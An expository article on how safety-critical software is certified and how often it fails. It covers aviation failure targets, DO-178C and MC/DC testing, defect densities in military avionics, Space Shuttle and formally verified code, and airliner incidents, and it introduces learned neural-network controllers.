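# What measured defect rates in safety-critical software imply for assuring learned policies

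## What do safety targets and software certification demand?

Safety-critical software is software whose misbehaviour can injure or kill people. It helps fly airliners, guide spacecraft and shut down nuclear reactors, and its developers follow strict rules for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing it. Some mistakes remain despite these rules. Regulators also set targets for how rarely dangerous events may occur, and aviation's strictest target is far below any failure rate that testing could measure in a practical time. Engineers now also build controllers by training neural networks, so nobody writes the control rule. How much engineers' knowledge of conventional software applies to these controllers depends first on what the targets mean and what developers must do for certification.

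A *defect*, or fault, is a mistake in a program, its design or its requirements that can make it behave wrongly on some input. A *failure* is an occasion when the running system does the wrong thing. One defect may cause thousands of failures or none. *Defect density* is the number of defects per thousand lines of code. *Failure rate* is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, or per demand for a system that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. A program with a lower defect density can have a higher failure rate, because one defect on a path that runs every minute causes far more failures than fifty defects on paths that almost never run.

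### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities set their targets for *failure conditions*, meaning dangerous states of the aircraft, such as a loss of all pitch control, whatever the cause. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how manufacturers can comply with its rules. The last column below gives the matching software level, a grade of rigour explained later.

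| Severity | Effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
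| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

British regulators worked out the billion-hour figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. They therefore allowed system failures as a whole to cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

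Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, also derives the limit from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, the limit for each condition is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour. That fleet is small by present standards. With 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours, a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would produce about fifty catastrophes over the life of the fleet.

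The figure is therefore a convention built on round numbers, and the FAA treats it as one. The agency does not regard it as a goal for accident rates or accept it as sufficient proof of safety. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying regulation and standardised the criteria for these analyses, but the agency kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats the division by one hundred and reports that the European regulator plans to apply the result to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities.

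### How a program that never wears out can have a failure rate

Engineers can calculate whether a hydraulic system meets such a target because manufacturers know from experience how often pumps and valves wear out or break. If two pumps fail independently, each about once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion.

Software has no such component rates. A program does not wear out, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so a second computer running the same code gives no protection against them. Under the FAA's definitions, an *error* can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation (here called a defect), and it may cause a failure but is not itself one.

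A failure rate for software nevertheless makes sense, because the inputs arrive at random even though the program is fixed. Suppose a program divides by the difference between two sensor readings without checking for zero. It fails whenever, and only when, the readings agree exactly. If they agree on average once in 50,000 flight hours, the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If an airline then fits coarser sensors whose readings agree ten times as often, the failure rate rises tenfold even though the code is the same.

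Let P(x) be the probability that input x arrives on a given demand, and let F be the set of inputs on which the program fails. The probability of failure per demand, p, is the sum of P(x) over all x in F. If p is small and the program receives n independent demands per hour, the failure rate is about n × p per hour. Developers determine F when they write the program. Engineers call P the *operational profile*, and it depends on the inputs the system meets in real use. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile.

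The guidance software for the Ariane rockets had been dependable on Ariane 4, but the system failed catastrophically on Ariane 5 because the software's assumptions about its surroundings no longer held. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) cites the case and describes this kind of problem as typical. In its judgement, simple coding errors cause far fewer failures than circumstances in real operation for which nobody specified any behaviour or the specified behaviour is wrong.

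### What DO-178C requires

The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can enumerate all their states. It instead accepts *development assurance*, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. For airborne software, the accepted guidance is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982 and describes DO-178C as an update of the 1992 version, DO-178B, with corrections, clarifications and new supplements on particular techniques. The older version still matters in practice, and an FAA circular gives developers guidance on using their existing DO-178B processes for new software.

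The aircraft's safety assessment sets the software level. If a program's misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophic condition, the program is level A. The developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. At each step they record which requirement each item comes from. This *traceability* lets a reviewer find requirements that nobody implemented and code that doesn't trace to any requirement. For some checks, the reviewer must be someone other than the author.

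Testing also starts from the requirements, and includes abnormal inputs. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how the demands under DO-178B grow from level E, which has no objectives, to level A. Tests must cover the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level requirements at levels A to C. Developers then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that these tests exercised. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, which means that every branching decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage.

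Structural coverage checks how thorough the tests are and helps to expose unintended functions. If the tests never run part of the code, the developers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. They are not allowed to fill the gap with a test written from the code, because such a test would tend to treat the program's actual output as correct and could pass a program that does the wrong thing.

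Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. The strict coverage criterion applies only to level A, so it must be the one objective that A adds to B. The two levels also differ in how much of the checking independent people must do. The permitted probability of the corresponding failure conditions differs by a factor of a hundred between A and B.

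### A decision with three conditions

Only level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A condition is a true-or-false expression that cannot be divided further, and a decision is the whole expression built from conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of the agency's software handbook, works through the decision "(A or B) and C". For illustration, let A mean that the left main wheels are on the ground, B that the right main wheels are, and C that the thrust levers are at idle. The aircraft permits reverse thrust when the decision is true. Four tests suffice:

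| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | true | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, and their outcomes differ. The same is true of tests 1 and 2 for B, and of tests 2 and 3 for C. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", weaker coverage could miss the mistake. One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would produce both outcomes, and the faulty program would pass both tests. Tests 2 and 4 expose the mistake because the faulty program blocks reverse thrust when only one set of wheels has touched down.

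MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, whereas testing every combination of n independent conditions needs 2ⁿ. For three conditions, the minimum is four tests instead of eight. For 36, it is 37 instead of about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to run at a hundred tests a second. Decisions that large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units from level A systems. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, more than 16,000 had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

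MC/DC tests little beyond the logic of the decision. All four tests can still pass if the sensor threshold for "wheels on the ground" is wrong, or if the requirement should have included a fourth condition.

### Why a software level carries no failure rate

Under DO-178C, developing software to a given level, even level A, does not assign it a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a safety analyst may not use the level to enter a rate in a calculation, as they would for a relay. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the aircraft's failure conditions have tolerable rates, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and the higher levels only add more of them. In his view, little attention has been paid to why more evidence of correctness should lead to fewer failures. One answer he discusses is that the extra work raises the probability that the software has no defects at all, which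 is a different claim from a low failure rate.

DO-178C omits failure rates for practical reasons. The main one is that industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists software reliability models, which are meant to predict failures from data gathered during development, among the standard's alternative methods. But the standard gives no guidance on using them, because its drafters did not trust the results of the models then available.

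The methods used to assess manufactured parts do not carry over to software. The National Research Council committee pointed out that physical behaviour is mostly continuous, so a few tests of a beam support conclusions about loads between those tested. In software, neighbouring inputs can take different paths and give unrelated results. A factory also makes thousands of identical parts, so testing a sample shows the quality of the process. A software team rarely makes the same thing twice, and even an excellent process can produce a badly flawed program. A software level also does not describe the operational profile, and a failure rate has no definite value without one. Confidence in level A software therefore rests on the work done on it and its record in service.

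Industrial practice looks more numerical. IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems, attaches bands of failure probability to four *safety integrity levels*:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (called on at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
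| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The bands apply to a complete safety function, such as "close the valve when the pressure exceeds the limit", including its sensors, electronics and software. Designers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures and compare it with the band. For software, the standard mostly recommends development techniques that become more stringent at each level, much as DO-178C sets objectives. Software can therefore be labelled level 4, meaning that it is intended for safety functions in that band, without anyone having measured its failure rate. The aviation target for catastrophic conditions is at the lower limit of the strictest band.

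### Controllers that nobody wrote

A *learned policy* is a controller whose mapping from observations to actions comes from training. For example, a small network could keep a car in its lane by computing a steering angle from three numbers: the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its angle to the lane, and its speed. Eight intermediate units each compute a weighted sum of these inputs, add a constant and replace any negative result with zero. A final unit computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of the eight results plus a constant. The controller has 41 adjustable numbers: 24 weights and eight constants in the intermediate units, and eight weights and one constant in the final unit.

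To train the network, engineers might record a skilled driver and collect thousands of pairs of sensor readings and steering angles. An algorithm then adjusts the 41 weights little by little until the network's output is close to the driver's choice on most of the pairs. A conventional programmer would have written a rule, such as steering back towards the centre in proportion to the distance from it, and a reviewer could have compared that rule with a requirement. The network's code contains only the arithmetic, which is short and easy to check, and almost any single run executes every line of it. The weights determine how the network steers. A requirement such as "stay within half a metre of the centre" still applies to the car as a whole, but no low-level requirement explains why the seventeenth weight is 0.83 rather than 0.79.

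## How many defects remain in software after certification?

Reviewers can compare every line of a conventional control program with its written requirements, but it is hard to establish how many mistakes they miss. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public evidence of the defect rate that level A software achieves, although the standard was then 22 years old. Daniels also found no evidence on whether defect rates differ between levels or what any single objective contributes, and doubted that manufacturers would release in-service data, or even that they had it.

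Daniels proposed an experiment instead. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would take the same program to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. Comparing the defects they found with the effort they spent would show what each level catches and how much work it takes. The experiment would reveal less about the defects that remain after level A, which researchers could only estimate from how quickly the rate of new discoveries fell.

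Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* categorizes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. A list of incidents can't give a defect density because it omits defects that haven't yet caused an incident. The closest measurements come from military aircraft, the Space Shuttle and a few projects whose developers used mathematical proof.

### Anomalies in military aircraft code

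Andy German summarised in CrossTalk (2003), a US journal of defence software, what *static analysis* (examining a program with tools and by reading it, without running it) had found in avionics code. German led a group at the British defence company QinetiQ that advised the UK Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. The systems analysed included flight controls, engine controls, warning systems and anti-skid brakes, and ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. Much of the analysis was retrospective, so it found defects that the developers' own checks had missed.

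German counted *anomalies*, meaning anything the analysis flags as wrong or suspect. One example is a path on which a program reads a variable before setting it, which could send an arbitrary value to a control surface. Another is a variable that the program sets twice without reading it in between, which often just wastes a little computing time.

The table gives anomalies per thousand lines. PL/M and Lucol are older languages for embedded controllers. SPARK is a version of Ada that leaves out features that are hard to analyse.

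| Language | Worst | Average | Best (automatically generated code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | – |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

The worst C code had an anomaly in every second line, but only about 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. German estimated that an average military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code, a tenth of its software. At the average Ada rate of 25 anomalies per 1,000 lines, that code would contain 12,500 anomalies, about 125 of them safety-related. In SPARK, it would contain 2,000 anomalies, about 20 of them safety-related. These figures are rough because the 1% is an average over all the programs, and the share may differ between languages.

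The rows also cover different programs, so the differences between them reflect how the teams worked as well as which language they used. A team that chooses SPARK has probably also decided to spend more on checking, and old programs in old languages come from teams with older development practices.

German also compared code produced to levels A and B of DO-178B and found no discernible difference in anomaly rates. German concluded that testing, however extensive, does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds, so developers need both. The comparison does not show that the extra work at level A is useless, because the MC/DC tests that only level A requires are designed to detect faulty logic in decisions, which may be a small part of what static analysis flags. German did not report the number of programs or the anomaly rate for each, so readers cannot tell how large a difference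 the comparison could have missed.

The analysts found "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels, meaning code that serves no purpose in the running program. Both levels require structural coverage checks, which should have exposed any dead code that the tests never ran.

### The Space Shuttle's error record

One program, the primary flight software of NASA's Space Shuttle, has a much fuller public record. NASA used its own process rather than certification under DO-178. The agency and its contractors tested each released version for up to another year before a review cleared it for a mission. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts the program at about 420,000 lines, with a further 1.4 million lines of software for building and testing it. About 275 people supported the work. Whenever they found a fault, they removed it, traced its cause, fixed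 the flaw in the process that had let it through and searched the program for similar faults.

Orr, who had worked on verifying the Space Shuttle's flight software, compiled its most dangerous errors in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). Before the first flight in April 1981, the team issued 16 major releases for testing and training and accepted 2,764 error reports as genuine, but did not record their severity. In later data, about one error in 50 in the ascent and entry software could have killed the crew. Orr applied that rate to the earlier reports and estimated that there were about 55 such errors before the first flight, but thought the early rate was probably higher.

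When Challenger was lost in January 1986, in an accident that the software did not cause, the Space Shuttle's software contained more than 300 errors that engineers would find over the next 25 years. That is about 0.7 errors per thousand lines in a program of 420,000 lines. The true density was higher, because this figure includes only errors that were found later. By the time of the accident, the Shuttle had been flying for nearly five years, and the software team had been adding new audits to look for hidden errors.

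NASA placed an error in its highest severity class if it could cause loss of control, an explosion or a similar hazard, however unlikely the circumstances. From 1981 onwards, engineers found 17 such errors in released software, all of them on the ground, ten by running the software and seven by analysing it. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, report that ten of the 17 flew, four of them in code that did not run. That leaves six, and Orr's breakdown also gives six errors that put crews at risk.

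One of the six was on board for the first flight. It showed up in September 1981, when the crew of the second flight were in a simulator, rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain after the failure of all three main engines. The last two engines failed about a second apart, and a routine for rerouting propellant restarted before it had finished setting itself up. The number it used to choose the next block of code was now invalid, but the program did not check it and jumped into unrelated code. All four primary computers locked up because they were running identical software. The crew switched to a fifth computer with a backup program from a different contractor, and it took over successfully.

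The team audited the program for other routines that need several passes to finish and could go wrong if interrupted. In March 1986 the team found another such error in the same propellant software. The audit should have caught it, but an analyst had apparently looked at the variable involved and explained the problem away. The error could occur only during 1.5 seconds of each ascent, in a kind of emergency that the simulators rarely ran.

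Errors in the same severity class could differ in likelihood by a factor of more than ten thousand, yet each adds one to the defect count. In 1984, accumulated changes to the software made it possible for two modules to run in the same 40-millisecond cycle. This would upset the timing between the "arm" and "fire" commands to the electronics that released the booster rockets and the fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of this at 1 in 6. Engineers at first believed that the electronics would tolerate the altered timing, but a hardware test just before the planned launch in August showed otherwise, and NASA delayed the flight to install a correction. The faulty version had already been on board for a launch attempt in June, which stopped six seconds before liftoff. Another of the 17 errors could occur only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, and Orr puts its chance at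 roughly 1 in 100,000.

Even trivial changes could be dangerous. For the fifth flight, programmers replaced a fixed acceleration limit of 0.05 g with a value that staff could set for each mission. Someone supplied the value in feet per second squared, so the software received 1.61 instead of 0.05. The developers had inspected the change but not tested it before release. Crew training exposed the mistake before the flight.

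### How the Shuttle software improved

In 1988, NASA hired an independent contractor to check the developer's work. Zelkowitz and Rus attribute 14 of the 17 most severe errors to the period before this change and the other three to the period after it. Nine of the earlier errors were in software that flew, compared with one of the later ones, which was in code that did not run. They credit much of the improvement to the independent checks, which cost about 3% of the annual software budget.

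The timing makes it hard to isolate the contractor's contribution. NASA grounded the Shuttle fleet for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and engineers used the time for extensive audits and tests. Orr lists five potentially fatal errors that engineers found during this period in software that had already flown. They found no more of that kind after flights resumed. The software was also maturing, and each new release left most of its code unchanged.

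Ogletree (2001), writing in *Space Shuttle GPCF* for the company that then developed the shuttle's software, reported an average of less than 0.1 product defects per thousand changed lines over the previous five years. A typical release changed only 2–3% of the program, and the team had refined its methods for small changes.

In November 1999 NASA approved a new function to screen hazardous commands from laptops to the Shuttle's payloads, the largest change to that part of the software in more than a decade. The testers received code with more errors than expected, and one module was three times as complex, on a standard measure, as any other in the program. The team corrected many of the errors before release, but delivered two months late. The team's usual defect rate was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a large piece of new code.

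NASA's risk analysts later estimated that the chance of a software error destroying the Shuttle during ascent was 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 on one of the last, in 2011. The first figure already allows for ejection seats, which later crews did not have, so the estimated risk from the software itself fell by more than a factor of seven. Over the same period, the estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle from all causes fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2% of the total at both dates. These figures come from a model, since no software error ever destroyed a Shuttle.

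### Software with proofs

The Shuttle team relied on tests, inspections and audits, all of which can miss a rare combination of events. *Formal methods* use mathematics to show that a program meets a precise specification on every input. Suppose a routine must keep an elevator command between −25 and +25 degrees. A verification tool starts from that condition at the end of the routine and works backwards along each path through the code, checking that the condition holds for every input. If the proof succeeds, no input within the tool's assumptions can produce a command outside that range. But the proof covers only the specified limit, so if the safe limit at high speed is really 10 degrees, the verified routine can still endanger the aircraft.

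Proof was also slow. German estimated that one person could check about five lines of code a day against a low-level mathematical specification. At that pace, checking the 500,000 safety-critical lines of an average military aircraft would take 100,000 person-days, or more than 400 person-years. SPARK's tools do a more limited kind of checking much faster. By 2003 they could analyse an average-sized avionics program in a lunch break. SPARK code also had the lowest average anomaly rate in German's table.

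Praxis, the British company behind the SPARK tools, also published defect densities for its own projects. *Correctness by Construction* (Hall and Chapman, 2002) describes a security system of about 100,000 lines for issuing smart-card certificates. Praxis specified it formally but wrote only part of it in SPARK. Users and developers found four defects in its first year of use, or 0.04 per thousand lines. For the US National Security Agency, Praxis then built Tokeneer, about 10,000 lines of SPARK that control entry to a secure room. Independent testers found no defects in it. After the agency published the code, outside researchers found some defects with other analysis tools.

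Researchers have also searched for mistakes in software that comes with a proof. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its central stages have a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves a program's behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it with Csmith, which generates random valid C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently mistranslated some valid program, but CompCert's mistakes came from parts or assumptions that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing, Csmith could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

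Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some in the specifications or the verification tools and others in the unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the operating system. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

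Both studies suggest that proof prevents defects in the parts of the software it covers, and that the remaining defects are concentrated at the boundary of what was proved. This matters for safety-critical systems because, as the National Research Council committee judged in 2007, wrong or missing requirements cause far more failures than coding errors do. Proofs about neural networks also depend on a correct specification.

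### Why the counts are hard to compare

The next table puts the main figures side by side. Several are simple divisions of published numbers.

| Software | What people counted | Lines they divided by | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, average Ada | All anomalies | All lines | 25 |
| Military aircraft, average Ada | Anomalies with safety implications | All lines | about 0.25 |
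| Shuttle, January 1986 | Errors that engineers found later | All lines | about 0.7 |
| Shuttle, nine releases of the 1990s | "Late" defects | Changed lines | about 0.5 |
| Shuttle, five years to 2001 | Product defects | Changed lines | under 0.1 |
| Praxis smart-card system | Defects in the first year of use | All lines | 0.04 |

The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest, but the rows measure different things. Average Ada code is far above the 1986 Shuttle software when all anomalies are counted, and below it when only safety-related anomalies are counted. The Shuttle figure covers errors of every severity, so the lower Ada figure does not show that the aircraft code is better.

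The line count used as the divisor matters as much as the defect count. An average Shuttle release changed about 45,000 lines out of 450,000, according to Zelkowitz and Rus. Nine defects in such a release would be 0.2 per thousand changed lines but only 0.02 per thousand lines of the whole program. The National Research Council gives a different program size, 420,000 lines. Organisations also count lines differently. If a programmer spreads one instruction over three lines of text, some tools count one line and others count three, which cuts the apparent defect density to a third.

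Counts of problem reports can overstate or understate the number of defects. Zelkowitz and Rus studied 164 reports in the three most serious classes from the Shuttle's independent contractor. More than half led to no change in the software, because the code was correct or the developer only needed to clarify or repeat a test. But a single report could cover 10 to 20 separate problems. Anomaly counts also depend on the checking rules. German noted about 220 suggested rules for C and about 80 for an early version of Ada. If analysts count every broken rule, C will look worse partly because it has more rules to break.

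Developers leave some known defects in place on purpose. Every edit can introduce a new mistake, so the Shuttle team often left harmless errors alone until it had another reason to change the same module. One of the contractor's more serious reports stayed open for 3,049 days, a delay that would suggest neglect in most projects.

Every count depends on the period it covers. The 0.5 in the table comes from 200 "late" defects in about 404,000 changed lines, and it is at least five times Ogletree's figure for an overlapping period. Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "late". Zelkowitz and Rus start the late period at the software's release in one place and 400 days before release in another. The earlier start would add errors that the developer found before handing the software over. Recent releases also tend to show fewer defects than old ones, because people have had less time to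 find them.

Measured defect density also depends on how thoroughly people search. German reported that independent reviewers reading the code found about 60% of the anomalies that analysts eventually found, so a project that stopped there would report a much lower density for the same program. Audits of the Shuttle software after the Challenger accident found errors that years of testing and flying had not revealed. Of the five potentially fatal errors that engineers found while the fleet was grounded, at least three had been in the software since the first flight.

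## How often does certified software fail in service?

The Space Shuttle flew for 30 years with dangerous errors in its software, but none of them destroyed a vehicle. Measuring how often software fails in service requires records of both the failures and the hours of operation. Companies that build aircraft systems rarely publish either, so most of the evidence comes from regulators' orders, accident investigations and a few military records.

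### Estimates from flight records

For civil aircraft, one public source of failure data is the *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. A researcher can count the directives that concern software and divide by the hours flown by the affected aircraft. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, suggests analysing directives to estimate how many dangerous faults a new system is likely to contain, and points to Shooman (1996), in *Avionics software problem occurrence rates*, as a precedent. Bishop also cites Shooman's study to support the view that avionics perform far better than anyone could have expected from testing alone. But directives don't match failures in service one to one. A failure that the crew handled easily may never lead to a directive, and a single directive may follow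 dozens of failures or a fault that engineers found on the ground.

Thacker and Ovadia (1979), in *Reliability Measurement For Operational Avionics Software*, had both error counts and flight hours for a program on the US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft. In the 13 months after its release in May 1977, the fleet flew about 158,600 hours. Users and maintainers found three errors, all early on and all minor annoyances. That is about one error per 53,000 hours (1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour). Thacker and Ovadia reported a mean time between failures of only 4,062 hours, but they had added the failure rates for the first three months instead of averaging them. Nobody found a serious error, but with so few flight hours, this rules out only serious-error rates above about one per 53,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

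The next release of the A-7 software had a much higher recorded error rate while the Navy was still testing it. In 388 hours of test flights it produced 19 errors, or about one every 20 hours, and one of them stopped the system completely. Some of the difference must arise because engineers correct errors before release, but some probably comes from reporting. The testers kept time logs and wrote detailed trouble reports, whereas many reports from the fleet were verbal and the records were incomplete. The office that maintained the F-111's software kept no logs of flight or computer time, so Thacker and Ovadia could not calculate an error rate for that software.

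The A-7 figures alone could not establish a dangerous failure rate nearly low enough for airliners. Bishop imagines an aircraft with 100 critical systems, each with a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, close to the lowest rate that realistic testing can demonstrate. The world's jet airliners fly about 50 million hours a year, so these systems would cause around 500,000 crashes a year. The actual number at the time was about 40, from all causes.

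Rushby roughly estimates the failure rate of recent flight software from the incidents that investigators have traced to it. If a program has failed once in ten million fleet flight hours, the best single estimate of its failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The software in the known incidents had run for far fewer than a billion hours, so Rushby puts the overall rate at around 10⁻⁷ per hour "or worse". That would be at least a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition, although most of these failures were not catastrophic.

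Rushby then asks how likely level A software is to be *perfect*, meaning that it would never suffer a safety failure however long it ran. The probability of failure is at most the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect software fails. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft has already pushed the second factor below 10⁻³, an overall failure probability of 10⁻⁷ implies that about one level A program in 10,000 is imperfect. That estimate looks optimistic, because the expected number of programs with any safety-related defect would be only 0.1 in a thousand, yet investigators have already found several. Rushby presents the calculation as a sketch, and it treats failures per hour and failures per demand as interchangeable.

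Regulators have also tried to use operating hours as evidence for certification. DO-178B allows developers to offer a product's service history in place of some of the usual work. *Software Service History Report* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002) describes how a standards committee tried to set a minimum length of service for each level of criticality but could not agree, partly because some members did not regard software reliability as a mature field. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) presents decision diagrams for judging whether a service history is relevant. Most paths through the diagrams end in discarding the history, often because nobody collected enough detail about how the product was used or how it failed.

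### Has software ever destroyed an airliner?

Daniels wrote in 2014 that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure, although more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. This is the best-known evidence that DO-178B works, but the strength of that evidence depends on what counts as a software failure.

Software that followed its requirements contributed to two Airbus A320 crashes. In 1993 an A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust, which help to slow the aircraft, because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered weight. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One of its thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The software blocked reverse thrust because a requirement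 allowed it only when both levers were at idle or in reverse.

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A function called MCAS automatically lowered the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) recounts that MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time and that Boeing's safety analyses had underestimated the risk. When the sensor gave falsely high readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Here too, the software did what its requirements specified.

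Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, count all three cases as failures of requirements. They restate the claim more narrowly, saying that nobody has ascribed the loss of an airliner to a failure of DO-178B software "to implement its requirements correctly". *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still repeats the older claim that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. That claim is defensible only if a program that follows a dangerous requirement does not count as having failed. Under the broader definition of failure used here, MCAS failed on both flights.

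The narrow claim still matters because DO-178B is mainly a standard for turning requirements into correct code, and the claim suggests that developers do this well. It gives much less assurance to passengers, who are also exposed to mistakes in the requirements.

Fleet hours give an upper limit on how often software contributes to airliner crashes. At Bishop's figure of 50 million hours a year, the world's airliners fly a billion hours in 20 years. If software had contributed to no crashes in that time, the rate of such crashes would be below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. With two crashes, the limit rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁹, and counting Warsaw and São Paulo as well raises it to about 9 × 10⁻⁹. All three limits are well below the 10⁻⁷ per hour that the Concorde calculation allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together.

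That average does not show the risk of a new design. Fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had entered service when regulators grounded the model, less than two years after its first commercial flight. Even if all of them had flown 3,000 hours a year for two full years, the fleet would have flown only 2.4 million hours. Two of them crashed, a rate of at least one crash per 1.2 million hours, or about 800 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The billion hours flown by other aircraft could not have shown this risk, because those aircraft did not have MCAS.

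Accident records also measure the whole aircraft, including its backups and pilots. A program can fail many times without causing an accident if crews keep recovering. Daniels worries that the industry has relied less on automation than it thought, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

### Incidents near Perth, on the Boeing 787 and on the Airbus A320

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through about 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when it pitched up without a command from the crew. It climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, low enough to set off the stall warning. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

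The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit contained several accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. One had failed in 2001, and the software had stopped using it. When a second failed in 2005, the software started using the first one again and passed its false readings to the flight computers. The unit had recorded the earlier failure in its maintenance memory, but the software did not check that memory at start-up. The FAA ordered airlines to install an earlier version of the software.

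To reproduce this failure, a tester would have had to fail one accelerometer, switch the unit off and on again, and then fail another. In service, four years passed between the two accelerometer failures. Millions of uneventful hours on other aircraft would have provided almost no evidence about this sequence, because very few of those aircraft were flying with a failed accelerometer.

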